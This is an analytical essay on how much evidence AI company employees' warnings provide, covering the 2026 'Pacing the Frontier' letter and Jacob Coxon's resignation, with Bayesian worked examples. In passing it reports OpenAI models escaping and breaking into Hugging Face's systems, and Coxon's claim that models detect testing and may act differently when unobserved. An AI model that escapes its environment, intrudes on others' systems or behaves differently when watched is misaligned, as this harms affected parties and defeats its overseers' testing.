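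A blind follower's agreement adds no evidence to the guru's assertion because it doesn't change the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the assertions if the claim is true divided by their probability if it is false. The probability that both people assert the claim is the probability that the guru asserts it, multiplied by the probability that the follower does so given that the guru has. For a blind follower, the second probability is 1 whether the claim is true or false, so it cancels out and leaves only the guru's own ratio.

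Like a blind follower, someone who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, or 40%, adds no evidence if he is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A second opinion adds evidence only if its holder is more likely to agree with the first person when that person is right than when that person is wrong.

Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second person may have their own evidence, like another eyewitness or a laboratory that ran a separate experiment. Or they may have listened to the first person's reasons, thought of objections the first person had missed, and found that the objections failed. Someone who read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a student and looked for flaws in it is a partial check on Bostrom, even though Bostrom gave them the idea. Ahmed and colleagues found that recruits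 to AI safety read the same few books, but that isn't enough to show that the recruits are followers. We would also need to know how readily readers of those books drop an argument when they find a flaw in it. That is hard to judge from people in AI safety alone, because most of the readers who dropped the argument don't work in the field.

Goldman adds that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. He would not side with creationists against evolutionary biologists even if the creationists outnumbered them, because he assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders.

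### Lackey's objection

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that a second opinion can add support even when it depends on the first. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett illustrates Lackey's argument with a story about cheating on a logic exam. You can't solve a problem, so you look at the answers of three classmates who are good at logic. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have another. But you saw Chad copy from Beth, so it is unclear whether to count the answers as two to one or one to one.

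Lackey replies that whether Chad's answer adds evidence depends on how he copied Beth's. If he checked her working first, her answer has survived a check and Anna's hasn't. If he only made sure that Beth was good at logic, his copying is still some evidence that she is, and you may not have been certain of that. Chad adds nothing only if he would have copied Beth no matter what she wrote. Lackey thinks Chad's irrationality explains why he doesn't count in that case, so we don't need a special rule about dependence.

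Her point applies to many people who sign letters about AI. An engineer who has worked beside a safety researcher for three years, and signs because she trusts him, is vouching for a colleague whose reliability outsiders can't judge. The engineer's signature is worth something even if she has never studied the question. Goldman would probably agree, because an engineer who would have refused to back a careless colleague is not a non-discriminating reflector.

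Barnett accepts much of this but shows that the number of people who agree can mislead even when everybody thinks independently and rationally. In one example, Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from the way it moves its head, while millions of other people judge by its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either one. A chicken walks by, and Dawn judges it female while the millions judge it male. A bystander who knows all this should think the two answers equally likely, because millions of uses of the strut method provide no more evidence than one. Barnett concludes that the value of a second opinion depends on whether we could have predicted it from the first, and that it adds nothing if we could have done so with certainty.

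The charge against AI staff fits the chicken case better than the guru case. It is hard to show that engineers at several companies obey a leader, but much easier to believe that people who learned to look for the same signs will honestly read an ambiguous test result the same way. The hundredth such reading then adds little to the first. Barnett's test also suggests that the warnings that are hardest to predict deserve the most attention, so a warning from a colleague who used to laugh at the subject should count for more than one from someone who has issued a warning every year for a decade.

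### Juries and common causes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem that people still use to argue for the wisdom of crowds. Suppose each juror is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three jurors is right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100%.

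Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, think this last conclusion has misled people, because real voters share influences other than the truth they are trying to find. These common causes can make many voters wrong together. Sunshine might put a whole jury in a forgiving mood. Misleading evidence is a more serious problem. If an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on the security footage, nearly every juror will vote to convict, and a larger jury will be even more likely to convict. In the theorem that Dietrich and Spiekermann prefer, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off somewhere below certainty, because some cases come with evidence that would fool almost anyone.

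When many AI employees give the same warning, their separate mistakes cancel out, but the mistakes they share do not. If the standard tests for deception in AI models were badly designed and made harmless models look deceptive, everyone who relied on those tests would be alarmed, and adding more such people would not correct the error. Likewise, a flawed test that made deceptive models look harmless would falsely reassure everyone who trusted it, however many they were.

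Dietrich and Spiekermann also defend discussion, which many people think makes a crowd's members less independent. Members who exchange evidence become better informed, and that makes the majority more reliable. People in AI safety use their forums and reading groups to pass on evidence as well as errors.

An influential thinker does limited damage too. Dietrich and Spiekermann report an older result in which each voter follows an opinion leader with some fixed probability and otherwise uses their own judgment. A very large group will still almost certainly be right if its members follow the leader rarely enough. Members who are right 60% of the time on their own can follow the leader up to one time in six, and those who are right 80% of the time can do so up to three times in eight. Above that limit, the majority will almost certainly be wrong whenever the leader is.

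### Five warnings

An example with invented numbers shows how much a suspicion of copying should matter. A listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and then five employees warn that it is. Each of them, like the engineer above, would warn with probability 0.6 if the model is dangerous and 0.2 if it is safe.

If five warnings are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 3, the listener multiplies the ratios and gets 243. That raises the odds from 1:9 to 27:1, or the probability from 10% to about 96%.

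Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all five are repeating one source, who would warn with the same probabilities. If the model is dangerous, the probability of hearing five warnings is 0.9 × 0.6⁵ + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 0.130. If it is safe, the probability is 0.9 × 0.2⁵ + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.0203. Five warnings are then only about 6.4 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe.

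| Chance that all five repeat one source | Likelihood ratio of the five warnings | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 243 | 96% |
| 10% | 6.4 | 42% |
| 50% | 3.4 | 27% |
| 100% | 3 | 25% |

Even a small suspicion that the people warning share a source greatly reduces how much their agreement is worth. Five independent people would all warn about a safe model only about once in 3,000 cases, so when all five do warn about a safe model, they nearly always share a source. Unanimity should therefore make the listener more suspicious of copying. In the second row, the listener starts with a 10% suspicion of copying and should raise it to about 77% after hearing five identical warnings.

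This part of the critics' case is therefore strong. Someone who treats five warnings from one community as five separate discoveries can end up far too confident, even if copying was unlikely to begin with.

But the ratio never falls below 3, the value of a single warning. In this model, dependence reduces the number of warnings that count, but it can't turn them into evidence that the AI is safe. Another warning from the same group can lower the ratio a little because it adds to the suspicion of copying. At a 10% suspicion, for example, three warnings have a ratio of 9.4 and five have a ratio of 6.4. Even a thousand would leave the listener at 25%, up from the 10% they started with. The warnings would count against the danger only if people were more likely to warn about safe models than about dangerous ones. If the shared source would have warned in any case, the listener would be back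 at 10%, but a critic who says this is making a claim about the source's judgment and needs separate evidence for it.

In the third row, where the suspicion of copying was 50%, the listener's confidence has reached 27%. One independent outsider with the same accuracy would raise this to about 53%. A sixth member of the group would put it at about 26%. Anyone who wants to persuade a sceptical public would do better to find one such outsider than to collect more signatures from colleagues.

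### Colleagues who saw different facts

A tie between two people weakens their agreement as evidence only if it makes them likely to be wrong together. Two friends from the same effective-altruism group might work at one company. One runs safety tests and reports that they were still going on the day after the model's release. The other works on the launch team and reports that the line for the testers' approval on the launch form was blank. Reading the same things could hardly have made one misremember a date and the other misread a form. Their reports are therefore almost as good evidence that the tests were unfinished at release as two strangers' reports would be.

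They could still have made the story up together, and a listener who suspects this should ask for the form. Their opinions are probably less independent than their reports, because they probably share an idea of how much testing is enough. If both add that the company is reckless, the second opinion is worth much less than the second report.

People with no ties to each other can still give accounts that depend entirely on the same source. Three reporters who have never met count as one source if they all quote the same anonymous official. In the OpenAI case, Sutskever was not an ally of Toner and McCauley, yet all three relied on Murati for some episodes. To judge whether accounts are independent, it is more useful to ask where each person learned a particular fact than who their friends are.

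### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that AI could make the future dramatically better. It also says that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities growing "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It argues that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone together. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

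The AI workers aren't asking anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they don't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). ABC7's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), therefore overstated their request.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on July 28, the day it was published, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Its website later showed 1,171, and the total was 1,324 by August 2, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). About 86% of the August 2 signatories had signed by the end of the first day, before they could have read much press coverage. They may still have known which colleagues and managers had signed.

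Some very senior people signed, including Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, also signed, as did Sutskever, now at Safe Superintelligence. Some of the others don't fit the usual picture of a doomer. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, had advised the Trump White House on AI. Joshua Achiam had called one of the principles in the 2024 letter "obviously crazy", but he signed this one.

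In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi reprints Andrew Trask's rough count of signatures by company from the first evening. Trask searched the letter's website for company names and took staff numbers from LinkedIn. He counted 546 signatures from Anthropic (9.8% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google (1.9%), or about 4% of the three companies' combined staff.

The 96% who did not sign also matter. In the example of the five warnings, everyone the listener heard from gave a warning. Under the same assumptions, someone who has an opinion and stays silent has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 divided by 0.8, or one half. Five independent warnings from a group of ten, with the other five silent, would have a combined ratio of about 7.6 instead of 243. Nobody can do this calculation for the letter, because employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with it, never seen it, disliked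 petitions or worried about their managers. But someone who cites the thousand signatures as a consensus of the industry's staff leaves out about 25,000 people at those three companies alone.

The signatories' employers are at least as plausible a common cause of their agreement as effective altruism, though most discussion of their independence has been about the latter. OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the letter, and Altman said on a podcast the same day that the world might have to pace AI development. An Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with the chief executive, which takes little courage and may even help a career. Kokotajlo, by contrast, was ready to give up most of what he owned. At Google and Meta, where ABC7 reported no endorsement from the company, a signature is probably somewhat better evidence of what the signatory thinks.

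### What the signatories had in common

Some signatories gave their reasons in comments on the website, and these vary a good deal. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Christian Ryan of Anthropic wrote as a foreigner who wants American support for the liberties of the free world. Laura Weidinger of Google worried about technology that does not serve the public interest. Zvi collected comments, including one in which an OpenAI employee who writes as viemccoy opposes stopping and looks forward to people living among many superintelligent machines. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

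A few comments rest on the writer's own work. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, cited two sets of tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software. Matthew Rahtz had spent three years at Google measuring what AI systems can do and was still shocked by the recent pace. Song and Rahtz had evidence of their own, which is the first way Goldman gives for a second opinion to count. But the site carried only 76 comments when it had 1,171 signatures, and people who write a comment have probably thought harder than those who don't. Most signatories have no public record of how they reached their view.

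The careful wording also makes the agreement less informative. Zvi, who strongly supports the letter, praises its drafters for choosing words that people with very different fears could accept. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, wants AI development to stop and thinks the wording is too soft. He suspects that the public will take "emerging risks" to mean misbehaving software, while some signatories mean human extinction. Zvi agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous. Broader wording attracts more signatures whether or not the most frightening interpretation is true. The signatures are good evidence that many insiders want a way to slow AI down if they have to, but much weaker evidence for any particular estimate of the danger, and they shouldn't be cited as if every signatory expected extinction.

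In a similar problem from statistics, *n* people each estimate a quantity, and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*. Their average is as precise as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. For 1,171 people, that is about 92 independent estimates if the correlation is 0.01, which would be hard to notice between two colleagues, and about 10 if it is 0.1.

Adding signatures barely raises the number of independent people the group is equivalent to. Going from 1,134 signatures to 1,324 adds about one independent person if the correlation is 0.01, and about a hundredth of a person if it is 0.1. However many people sign, the total can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

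The formula applies to averages of estimates, such as guesses at the weight of an ox, so it is only an analogy here. A signature is a yes from someone who chose to give it, and nobody has measured the correlation between the signatories' errors, though it is surely higher within a company than between rivals. The formula therefore can't establish that 1,171 signatures are worth only ten independent ones. It does show that a very large number of signatures can be worth far fewer independent ones even if no signatory copied another, but ten independent people with inside knowledge would still deserve a hearing.

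### A commercial motive as the common cause

Other critics think the signatories share a commercial motive. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter that surveyed the hostile reactions, the most common complaint was that employees were asking the government to stop work they could stop themselves. Another was that the leading companies wanted rules that would keep newcomers out. If the companies did want such rules, their employees might sign whether or not AI is dangerous, and their signatures would be weak evidence of the danger.

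A shared financial interest can distort a whole body of opinion. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This could happen without a conspiracy, because each company-sponsored researcher had a similar reason to favor the drug.

It is hard to tell whether AI staff would gain or lose financially from a slowdown. Many of them own shares in their employers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%, so a real slowdown could be very expensive for them. Limits at the frontier would also restrict the leading companies first and give their rivals time to catch up. On the other hand, strict licensing could protect a leader for years. The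 letter does not specify the tools, so either outcome is possible. The commercial motive is a fair reason to read any detailed proposal from these companies carefully, but it does not explain well why junior engineers at four competing firms would all sign.

### The Stanford Review's investigation

On October 29, 2026, the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper at Stanford, published the fullest version of the claim that the warnings were a campaign. In *INVESTIGATION*, Wang (2026) describes a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Wang says they sought influence over the debate by using the letter, Coxon's resignation, and an earlier incident in which OpenAI models escaped and broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face.

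The first part of the case is the timing. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 21. Two days later Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of another AI bill. The letter followed on July 28. Wang adds that Anthropic is the second-largest contributor to Lieu's campaign and the largest to Obernolte's.

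The second part is about the two nonprofits that gave the letter organisational support, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Page Hedley and Steven Adler lead Guidelight. Hedley has had an account on the effective-altruism forum since 2015, spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016, and was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. Hedley also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Moskovitz's foundation. Adler gave to a political committee whose money comes mostly from a group that Anthropic funds. Encode's backers include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which relies heavily on Jaan Tallinn's money.

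Hedley has long-standing ties to the movement. The evidence linking Adler to it is weaker. Wang cites Adler's earlier job at the Roots of Progress Institute, but that institute promotes technological progress, so having worked there hardly suggests that he is part of a plot to slow technology down. Adler's donation to a committee that Anthropic also supports is weak evidence that he follows the company's positions, particularly since he told a reporter that Anthropic does not speak for the AI safety community. He had also worked on safety at OpenAI, so he had his own reasons to organise such a letter.

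The dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because it is normal for a congressman to introduce a bill two days after a frightening news story, and Lieu named the incident as his reason. US law bars companies from giving directly to candidates for Congress, so contributor rankings like the ones Wang cites count money from employees and the company's political committee. The rankings show that people at Anthropic supported these two men, but not that anyone there wrote the bills or chose when to introduce them.

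Even so, Wang is right that somebody coordinated the letter. For more than a thousand people at rival companies to sign the same text on the same day, someone had to draft it, pass it around, collect names and choose the date. The identical wording and simultaneous timing are therefore not evidence of anything. Nobody should describe the letter as spontaneous, and readers are entitled to know who paid the organisers.

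The signatories' belief would be coordinated only if the organisers were the reason they held the view, or said they held it. In that case, they would have signed whether or not there was anything to worry about. Hedley's 2016 conference talk is no evidence that Meta's chief scientist is insincere or mistaken. Wang also describes the letter as a call for the government to slow AI down, which makes it look closer to the campaign's supposed aim than it was.

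A rival open letter, dated July 24, the same month as "Pacing the Frontier", defended AI models that anyone can download. Willison writes that Microsoft shepherded it. Some 235 companies and organisations with money at stake signed, including Nvidia and Amazon, and OpenAI joined later. Anyone who rejects "Pacing the Frontier" because nonprofits arranged it should also reject this letter because Microsoft arranged it. It would be more sensible to read the arguments in both.

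If one group had planned what the signatories and organisers believe, we might also expect its members to agree about what to do next, but they don't. In November, Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, attacked a post by Scott Alexander, a blogger many rationalists admire, on whether one company should unilaterally stop training new models. Irving thinks it should, at least for a limited time, and could resume if nobody followed. On December 1, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, criticised Amodei for thinking a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China.

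These quarrels are good evidence that the people involved don't follow a single party line, but much weaker evidence that they formed their views of the danger independently. Catholics and Protestants disagreed violently about the Church without being independent witnesses to the existence of God. Irving, Alexander, Lifland and Amodei all think that superintelligent machines may arrive and may be dangerous, and they learned to discuss the question in overlapping circles. A listener can reject Wang's campaign and still give their agreement much less weight than four independent opinions.

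Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes the opposite complaint about the same ties, and argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies to slow them and too willing to hand the future to AI. Wang thinks the network is using its contacts to slow the industry. Both can point to real grants and jobs, so the existence of those ties doesn't show which critic is right.

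The public would learn much more from an anonymous poll of all the AI companies' technical staff, run by someone with no stake in the answer, than from another list of employees' ties to effective altruism. Employees could answer without seeing who else had signed or what their chief executive thought, and the poll would include people who never sign letters. If employees also described what they had seen at work that changed their minds, outsiders could begin to distinguish people like Dawn Song, who have their own evidence, from colleagues who were only going along.

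## Staff who held the view before they were hired

Some critics accept that an employee who warns about AI is sincere but point out that the employee already feared AI when hired. They conclude that the employee learned nothing inside the company, so the public should treat the warning as one more outsider's opinion. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, prompted most of this criticism.

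### What Coxon reported

Coxon wrote on X that he had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. His job was therefore to make models more capable, and he was not one of the safety staff. In the post, which the news site Harici reproduces, he said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He was most worried about AI that improves its own abilities, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026).

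More than 100 million people saw the posts within days, though Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the warning was familiar. The warning was mostly a judgment of conduct and a forecast, which are the kinds of claim that a worldview affects most.

Coxon gave more detail the next day in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said that models now know when people are testing them and think about it, and that this was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs." If he is right, a good test result is less reassuring, because the model may behave differently when it thinks nobody is testing it. Coxon was making a factual claim, which anyone with access to the models can check.

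He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He feared it would do so later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Admitting that he had seen no lapse makes him more credible, since someone who only wanted to hurt Anthropic could have exaggerated something. But it also weakens his accusation, because his main reason for calling the company irresponsible must then be that it is racing to build such systems at all. Outsiders already knew about the race and can judge it themselves.

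### Goertzel's case

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI and has spent decades trying to build it, at first more or less believed the story. After his son looked into Coxon's past, Goertzel wrote *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), which argues that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who went into the industry and then chose when to speak out, with the support of an effective-altruist network. Goertzel thinks Coxon's fears are heartfelt and does not question his ability. Coxon won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and studied mathematics at Cambridge, and Goertzel says he would probably hire him for pretraining if he weren't a doomer.

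The argument depends on what Coxon believed before he joined OpenAI in about 2023, and some of the evidence about that is much better than the rest.

Newspeak House's *Fellowship* page confirms that Coxon was a fellow there in 2021. The London institution calls itself a college of political technology. His entry reads "Applying mathematics and data science to inefficient markets" and mentions neither AI nor effective altruism, although a fellow in the next cohort listed effective altruism as an interest. Goertzel says that Newspeak House has reportedly taken money from two effective-altruist funds. But its fellows have also included a Wikipedia administrator and a UN migration analyst, so the fellowship is very weak evidence of Coxon's view of AI.

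A scholarship would be better evidence, but it is less well documented publicly. Goertzel writes that in 2022 Coxon received $20,159 from a "long-term future scholarship" programme at Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He relies on the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings. The Center is a conservative group that investigates charities, and Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip."

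The programme existed. Longterm Wiki's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* reproduces a February 2022 record of Open Philanthropy recommending about $4.8 million for people early in their careers, enough for some 240 awards of that size. Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF*, its tax return for the year to June 2023, shows that it made study grants to individuals and gave $1.2 million to 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers adviser. These documents make the award plausible but do not establish that Coxon received it. Private foundations list their grants in their tax returns, so the Capital Research Center could settle the matter by publishing the relevant page.

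Goertzel then cites 80,000 Hours' advice to take a job at a leading AI company and change it from within, and infers that Coxon was following that advice. This is a guess about Coxon's motives, and his career only partly fits it. 80,000 Hours mostly listed safety jobs, but Coxon spent three years making models more capable. People who hope to change a company from within also don't usually leave after four months, though Coxon may have tried and given up.

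On September 24 the technology publication Pirate Wires cited anonymous sources who said that DEY., a public-relations firm with many clients in AI safety, was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had said he was not working with any third-party organisation. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026) includes the post. If the sources are right, Coxon misled people about the help he had, and listeners should trust him a little less when they have only his word. It would not show that anyone planned his resignation, since someone whose post has reached 100 million people may well want help with interview requests. One source also said that the firm had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. That would suggest that somebody knew the date beforehand, but people often tell a few friends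 before they quit.

Coxon's account doesn't make clear when he became worried. He told Axios that he left because the models were getting harder to monitor while the pressure to win was growing. Goertzel complains that Coxon did not present himself as someone who already held these views. The complaint is partly fair, because readers would have wanted to know about his scholarship from the movement's largest donor. But Goertzel was summarizing the coverage when he described a programmer who took a fresh look at his work one day and was horrified, and Coxon's announcement did not say that the job had changed his mind.

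If the scholarship is real, Coxon probably told a funder in 2022 that he wanted to improve the long-term future. He may not have been thinking mainly of AI, because that phrase also covers pandemics and he had worked as a biostatistician. Still, Goertzel is probably right that Coxon was sympathetic to these ideas before he joined OpenAI.

### What a believer's protest is worth

Goertzel concludes that Coxon viewed whatever he saw inside the companies through an "EA/doomer lens", and adds that this is fine in itself. Critics who say Coxon learned nothing inside are making a stronger claim. They need to show that he would have resigned no matter what he found there, and his earlier belief doesn't show that.

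An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A company employs a believer, who feared AI before joining, and a colleague, who had never thought much about it. The believer has a 50% chance of resigning in protest if the company is reckless and a 25% chance if it is not. For the colleague, the chances are 10% and 1%. A listener initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the company is reckless.

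| What the listener learns | Probability if reckless | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The believer protests | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 18% |
| The colleague protests | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 53% |
| The believer stays | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 7% |
| The colleague stays | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 9% |

The critics are right that the colleague's protest is much stronger evidence, because she would almost never resign from a careful company. But the believer's protest still nearly doubles the listener's estimate, because although he resigns too readily, he is more likely to resign when something is wrong.

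The same readiness to see danger that makes the believer prone to false alarms also makes his decision to stay more reassuring than his colleague's. She would probably have stayed at a reckless company too, so her staying is little evidence that this one is careful. He was looking for trouble, so if he stays, he may not have found any.

Anyone who gives no weight to the resignation of an employee who was already worried about AI when he was hired must also give no weight to his staying. If he is as likely to resign from a careful company as from a reckless one, he is also as likely to stay at either, so neither choice is evidence of how careful the company is. A company therefore can't cite its worried employees as a sign that it is careful and also dismiss their resignations.

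This reasoning also gives Anthropic a better defence than Coxon's scholarship does. Suppose the company employed ten such believers and only one resigned. If they decided independently, the listener should multiply the ratio of 2 for the protest by 0.67 for each of the nine who stayed. The result, about 0.05, would lower the listener's estimate from 10% before the resignation to about 0.6%. This calculation is far too simple for a real company, where believers may stay because they like their colleagues, own shares, or think they can do more good inside. Each of these reasons makes staying less informative, but someone who cites Coxon's resignation still has to consider how many people with similar fears kept their jobs.

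Whatever Coxon believed in 2022, it did not stop him from joining OpenAI and then Anthropic, so it can't by itself explain why he left in September 2026. He may have learned something inside the company. He may also have been reacting to public events, since he told Axios that the year's many cyber incidents at AI companies had made the danger evident. Or he may have been waiting for a good moment, as Goertzel thinks. His resignation is evidence from inside the company only to the extent that he left because of something he learned there.

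### Selection into and out of the companies

The same problem arises with the opinions of a whole workforce. Suppose 5% of the engineers who could work at an AI company are worried about extinction, and they are ten times as likely as the others to take a job there. About a third of the company's new engineers will then be worried on their first day, before they have seen any confidential results. A journalist who found that a third of the staff feared extinction might conclude that they had seen something terrible at work, even though they were already afraid when the company hired them.

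People who leave or never join also skew staff opinion. Someone who thinks that building AGI is indefensible won't apply, and someone who comes to think so after joining may quit, as Coxon did. Optimists have reasons to join, since the work is exciting and the shares could be worth a great deal. The people who remain could therefore be more or less alarmed than qualified people in general, and knowing that some of them were effective altruists doesn't show which.

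Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees of AI companies are generally more concerned, as The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports. At Anthropic, most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, and early staff tend to become senior staff. The pattern Marks describes could exist there even if nobody had changed their mind since joining, so it doesn't show that people grow more worried as they see more of the confidential evidence.

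A company could investigate whether employees were worried before they were hired by asking recruits to estimate the risk on their first day and repeating the question every year. If the unworried recruits became worried, selection at hiring couldn't explain the change, though the influence of colleagues still could. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) describes a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025 at which the organiser told nearly five hundred people that he didn't think "we're gonna make it." Some of them worked for organisations that are trying to build or contain AI. An engineer who spends her evenings among such people might become more afraid without seeing anything alarming at work. The company could partly separate social influence from the effect of evidence seen at work by comparing employees who see the results of dangerous-capability tests with similar employees who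 don't.

Duncan argues that the public has to understand this subculture to judge how serious Coxon's warning is. The community's history helps readers judge its shared opinions, but the account of the ceremony gives no evidence that Coxon attended. Critics can't use the community's strangest events to explain his resignation unless they can show that he was connected to them.

### When the evidence came first

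Goertzel stresses that Coxon was an effective altruist before he was a hands-on AI researcher. Even if that is true, the evidence may have come before the ideology. A geologist might study a volcano's past eruptions, conclude that the town below is in danger, join a campaign for an evacuation plan, and then take a job at the observatory. When she later warns the town, an opponent could truthfully say that she was a campaigner before she ever read the observatory's instruments. But she joined the campaign because of evidence from past eruptions, which anyone can examine.

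Some people came to AI safety after reading an argument about advanced AI or seeing how quickly language models were improving, and then looked for others who took the subject seriously. Others probably joined effective altruism to give money to the poor, made friends there, and picked up its views on AI from them. Both kinds of member look the same from outside, so critics and defenders need to know how a particular person came to the view.

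In the volcano case, townspeople who have already read about the past eruptions should not count them a second time just because the geologist finds them frightening. Her job at the observatory adds only what she has learned from the instruments. Similarly, much of what made people fear AI before they joined a company was public, so listeners who have already considered it should ask what an insider has learned since.

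A person who has worried about AI for years can still change their view in response to new evidence. Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI long before this dispute, responded to Coxon's resignation by writing that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. According to The Next Web, he thought a rapid acceleration in AI's abilities could cause an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A critic could have predicted that Christiano would be concerned about AI, but not that he would now consider the danger so close. That change is more informative than his concern alone, and he attributes it to progress that others can examine.

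### The price of leaving

Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before their shares vest, and Coxon left after about four. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation," in answer to the suspicion that talk of extinction is a form of advertising. If he had wanted to profit from his shares, he would have done better to stay about two more months, particularly as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

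He kept his shares in OpenAI, which could lose value if his warning leads to strict limits on AI, so he had some financial reason to stay quiet. He accused both OpenAI and its competitor in the same post, which weakens any suspicion that he was trying to damage the competitor.

Forfeiting his shares is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, although Axios did not report how much they were worth. The sacrifice may also benefit him. He became famous within a day, and by Goertzel's account he told TIME that he hopes to do work like that of Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which explains to the public what the next few years of AI may bring. Having forfeited shares is a useful credential for someone starting that career. This possible benefit makes the sacrifice somewhat weaker evidence, but it gives no reason to think he is lying, and Goertzel, his most detailed critic, believes he means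 it.

A sincere fear can still be unjustified. In the autumn of 1844, some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected Christ to return that October. Their belief was sincere but false. People may check their reasoning before making a large sacrifice, so the sacrifice is slight evidence that they thought it through. Afterwards, it makes them less willing to question the belief, because it is painful to admit having given up so much for a mistake.

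### What Coxon's colleagues confirmed

Coxon wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely think it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade." His description of what staff think could be accurate even if AI is harmless. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but he hears "the same people express fear privately," according to The Washington Times (2026).

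His former colleagues are good witnesses on this point. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that staff earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. He put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Anthropic had an obvious reason to deny this, but The Next Web reports that its spokesperson told CNBC the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) found that leading researchers routinely discuss such estimates, some far above 20%.

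A shared worldview hardly weakens this testimony. If Hubinger and Marks both learned to think about AI in the same circles, that may explain their fear, but it doesn't make them less reliable in reporting it. Each knows his own opinion and has heard those of many colleagues.

But they did not confirm everything in Coxon's sentence. "By the end of the decade" most naturally means by about 2030, whereas Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036. The word "could" fits a risk of 1% as well as a risk of 50%. "The people building AI" number many thousands, most of whom have said nothing publicly. Hubinger works among people who chose to study the danger, so his impression of what staff believe may not apply to colleagues who build data centers or sell subscriptions. The public can be confident that many well-informed people at these companies take extinction seriously, but it doesn't know what share of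 the staff they make up or how high most of them put the risk.

Hubinger's and Marks's replies also don't show that they agree with Coxon that neither company is acting responsibly. Both still worked at Anthropic, and a person can think both that AI may kill everyone and that Anthropic is handling the danger better than anyone else would. Many people joined the company for roughly that reason.

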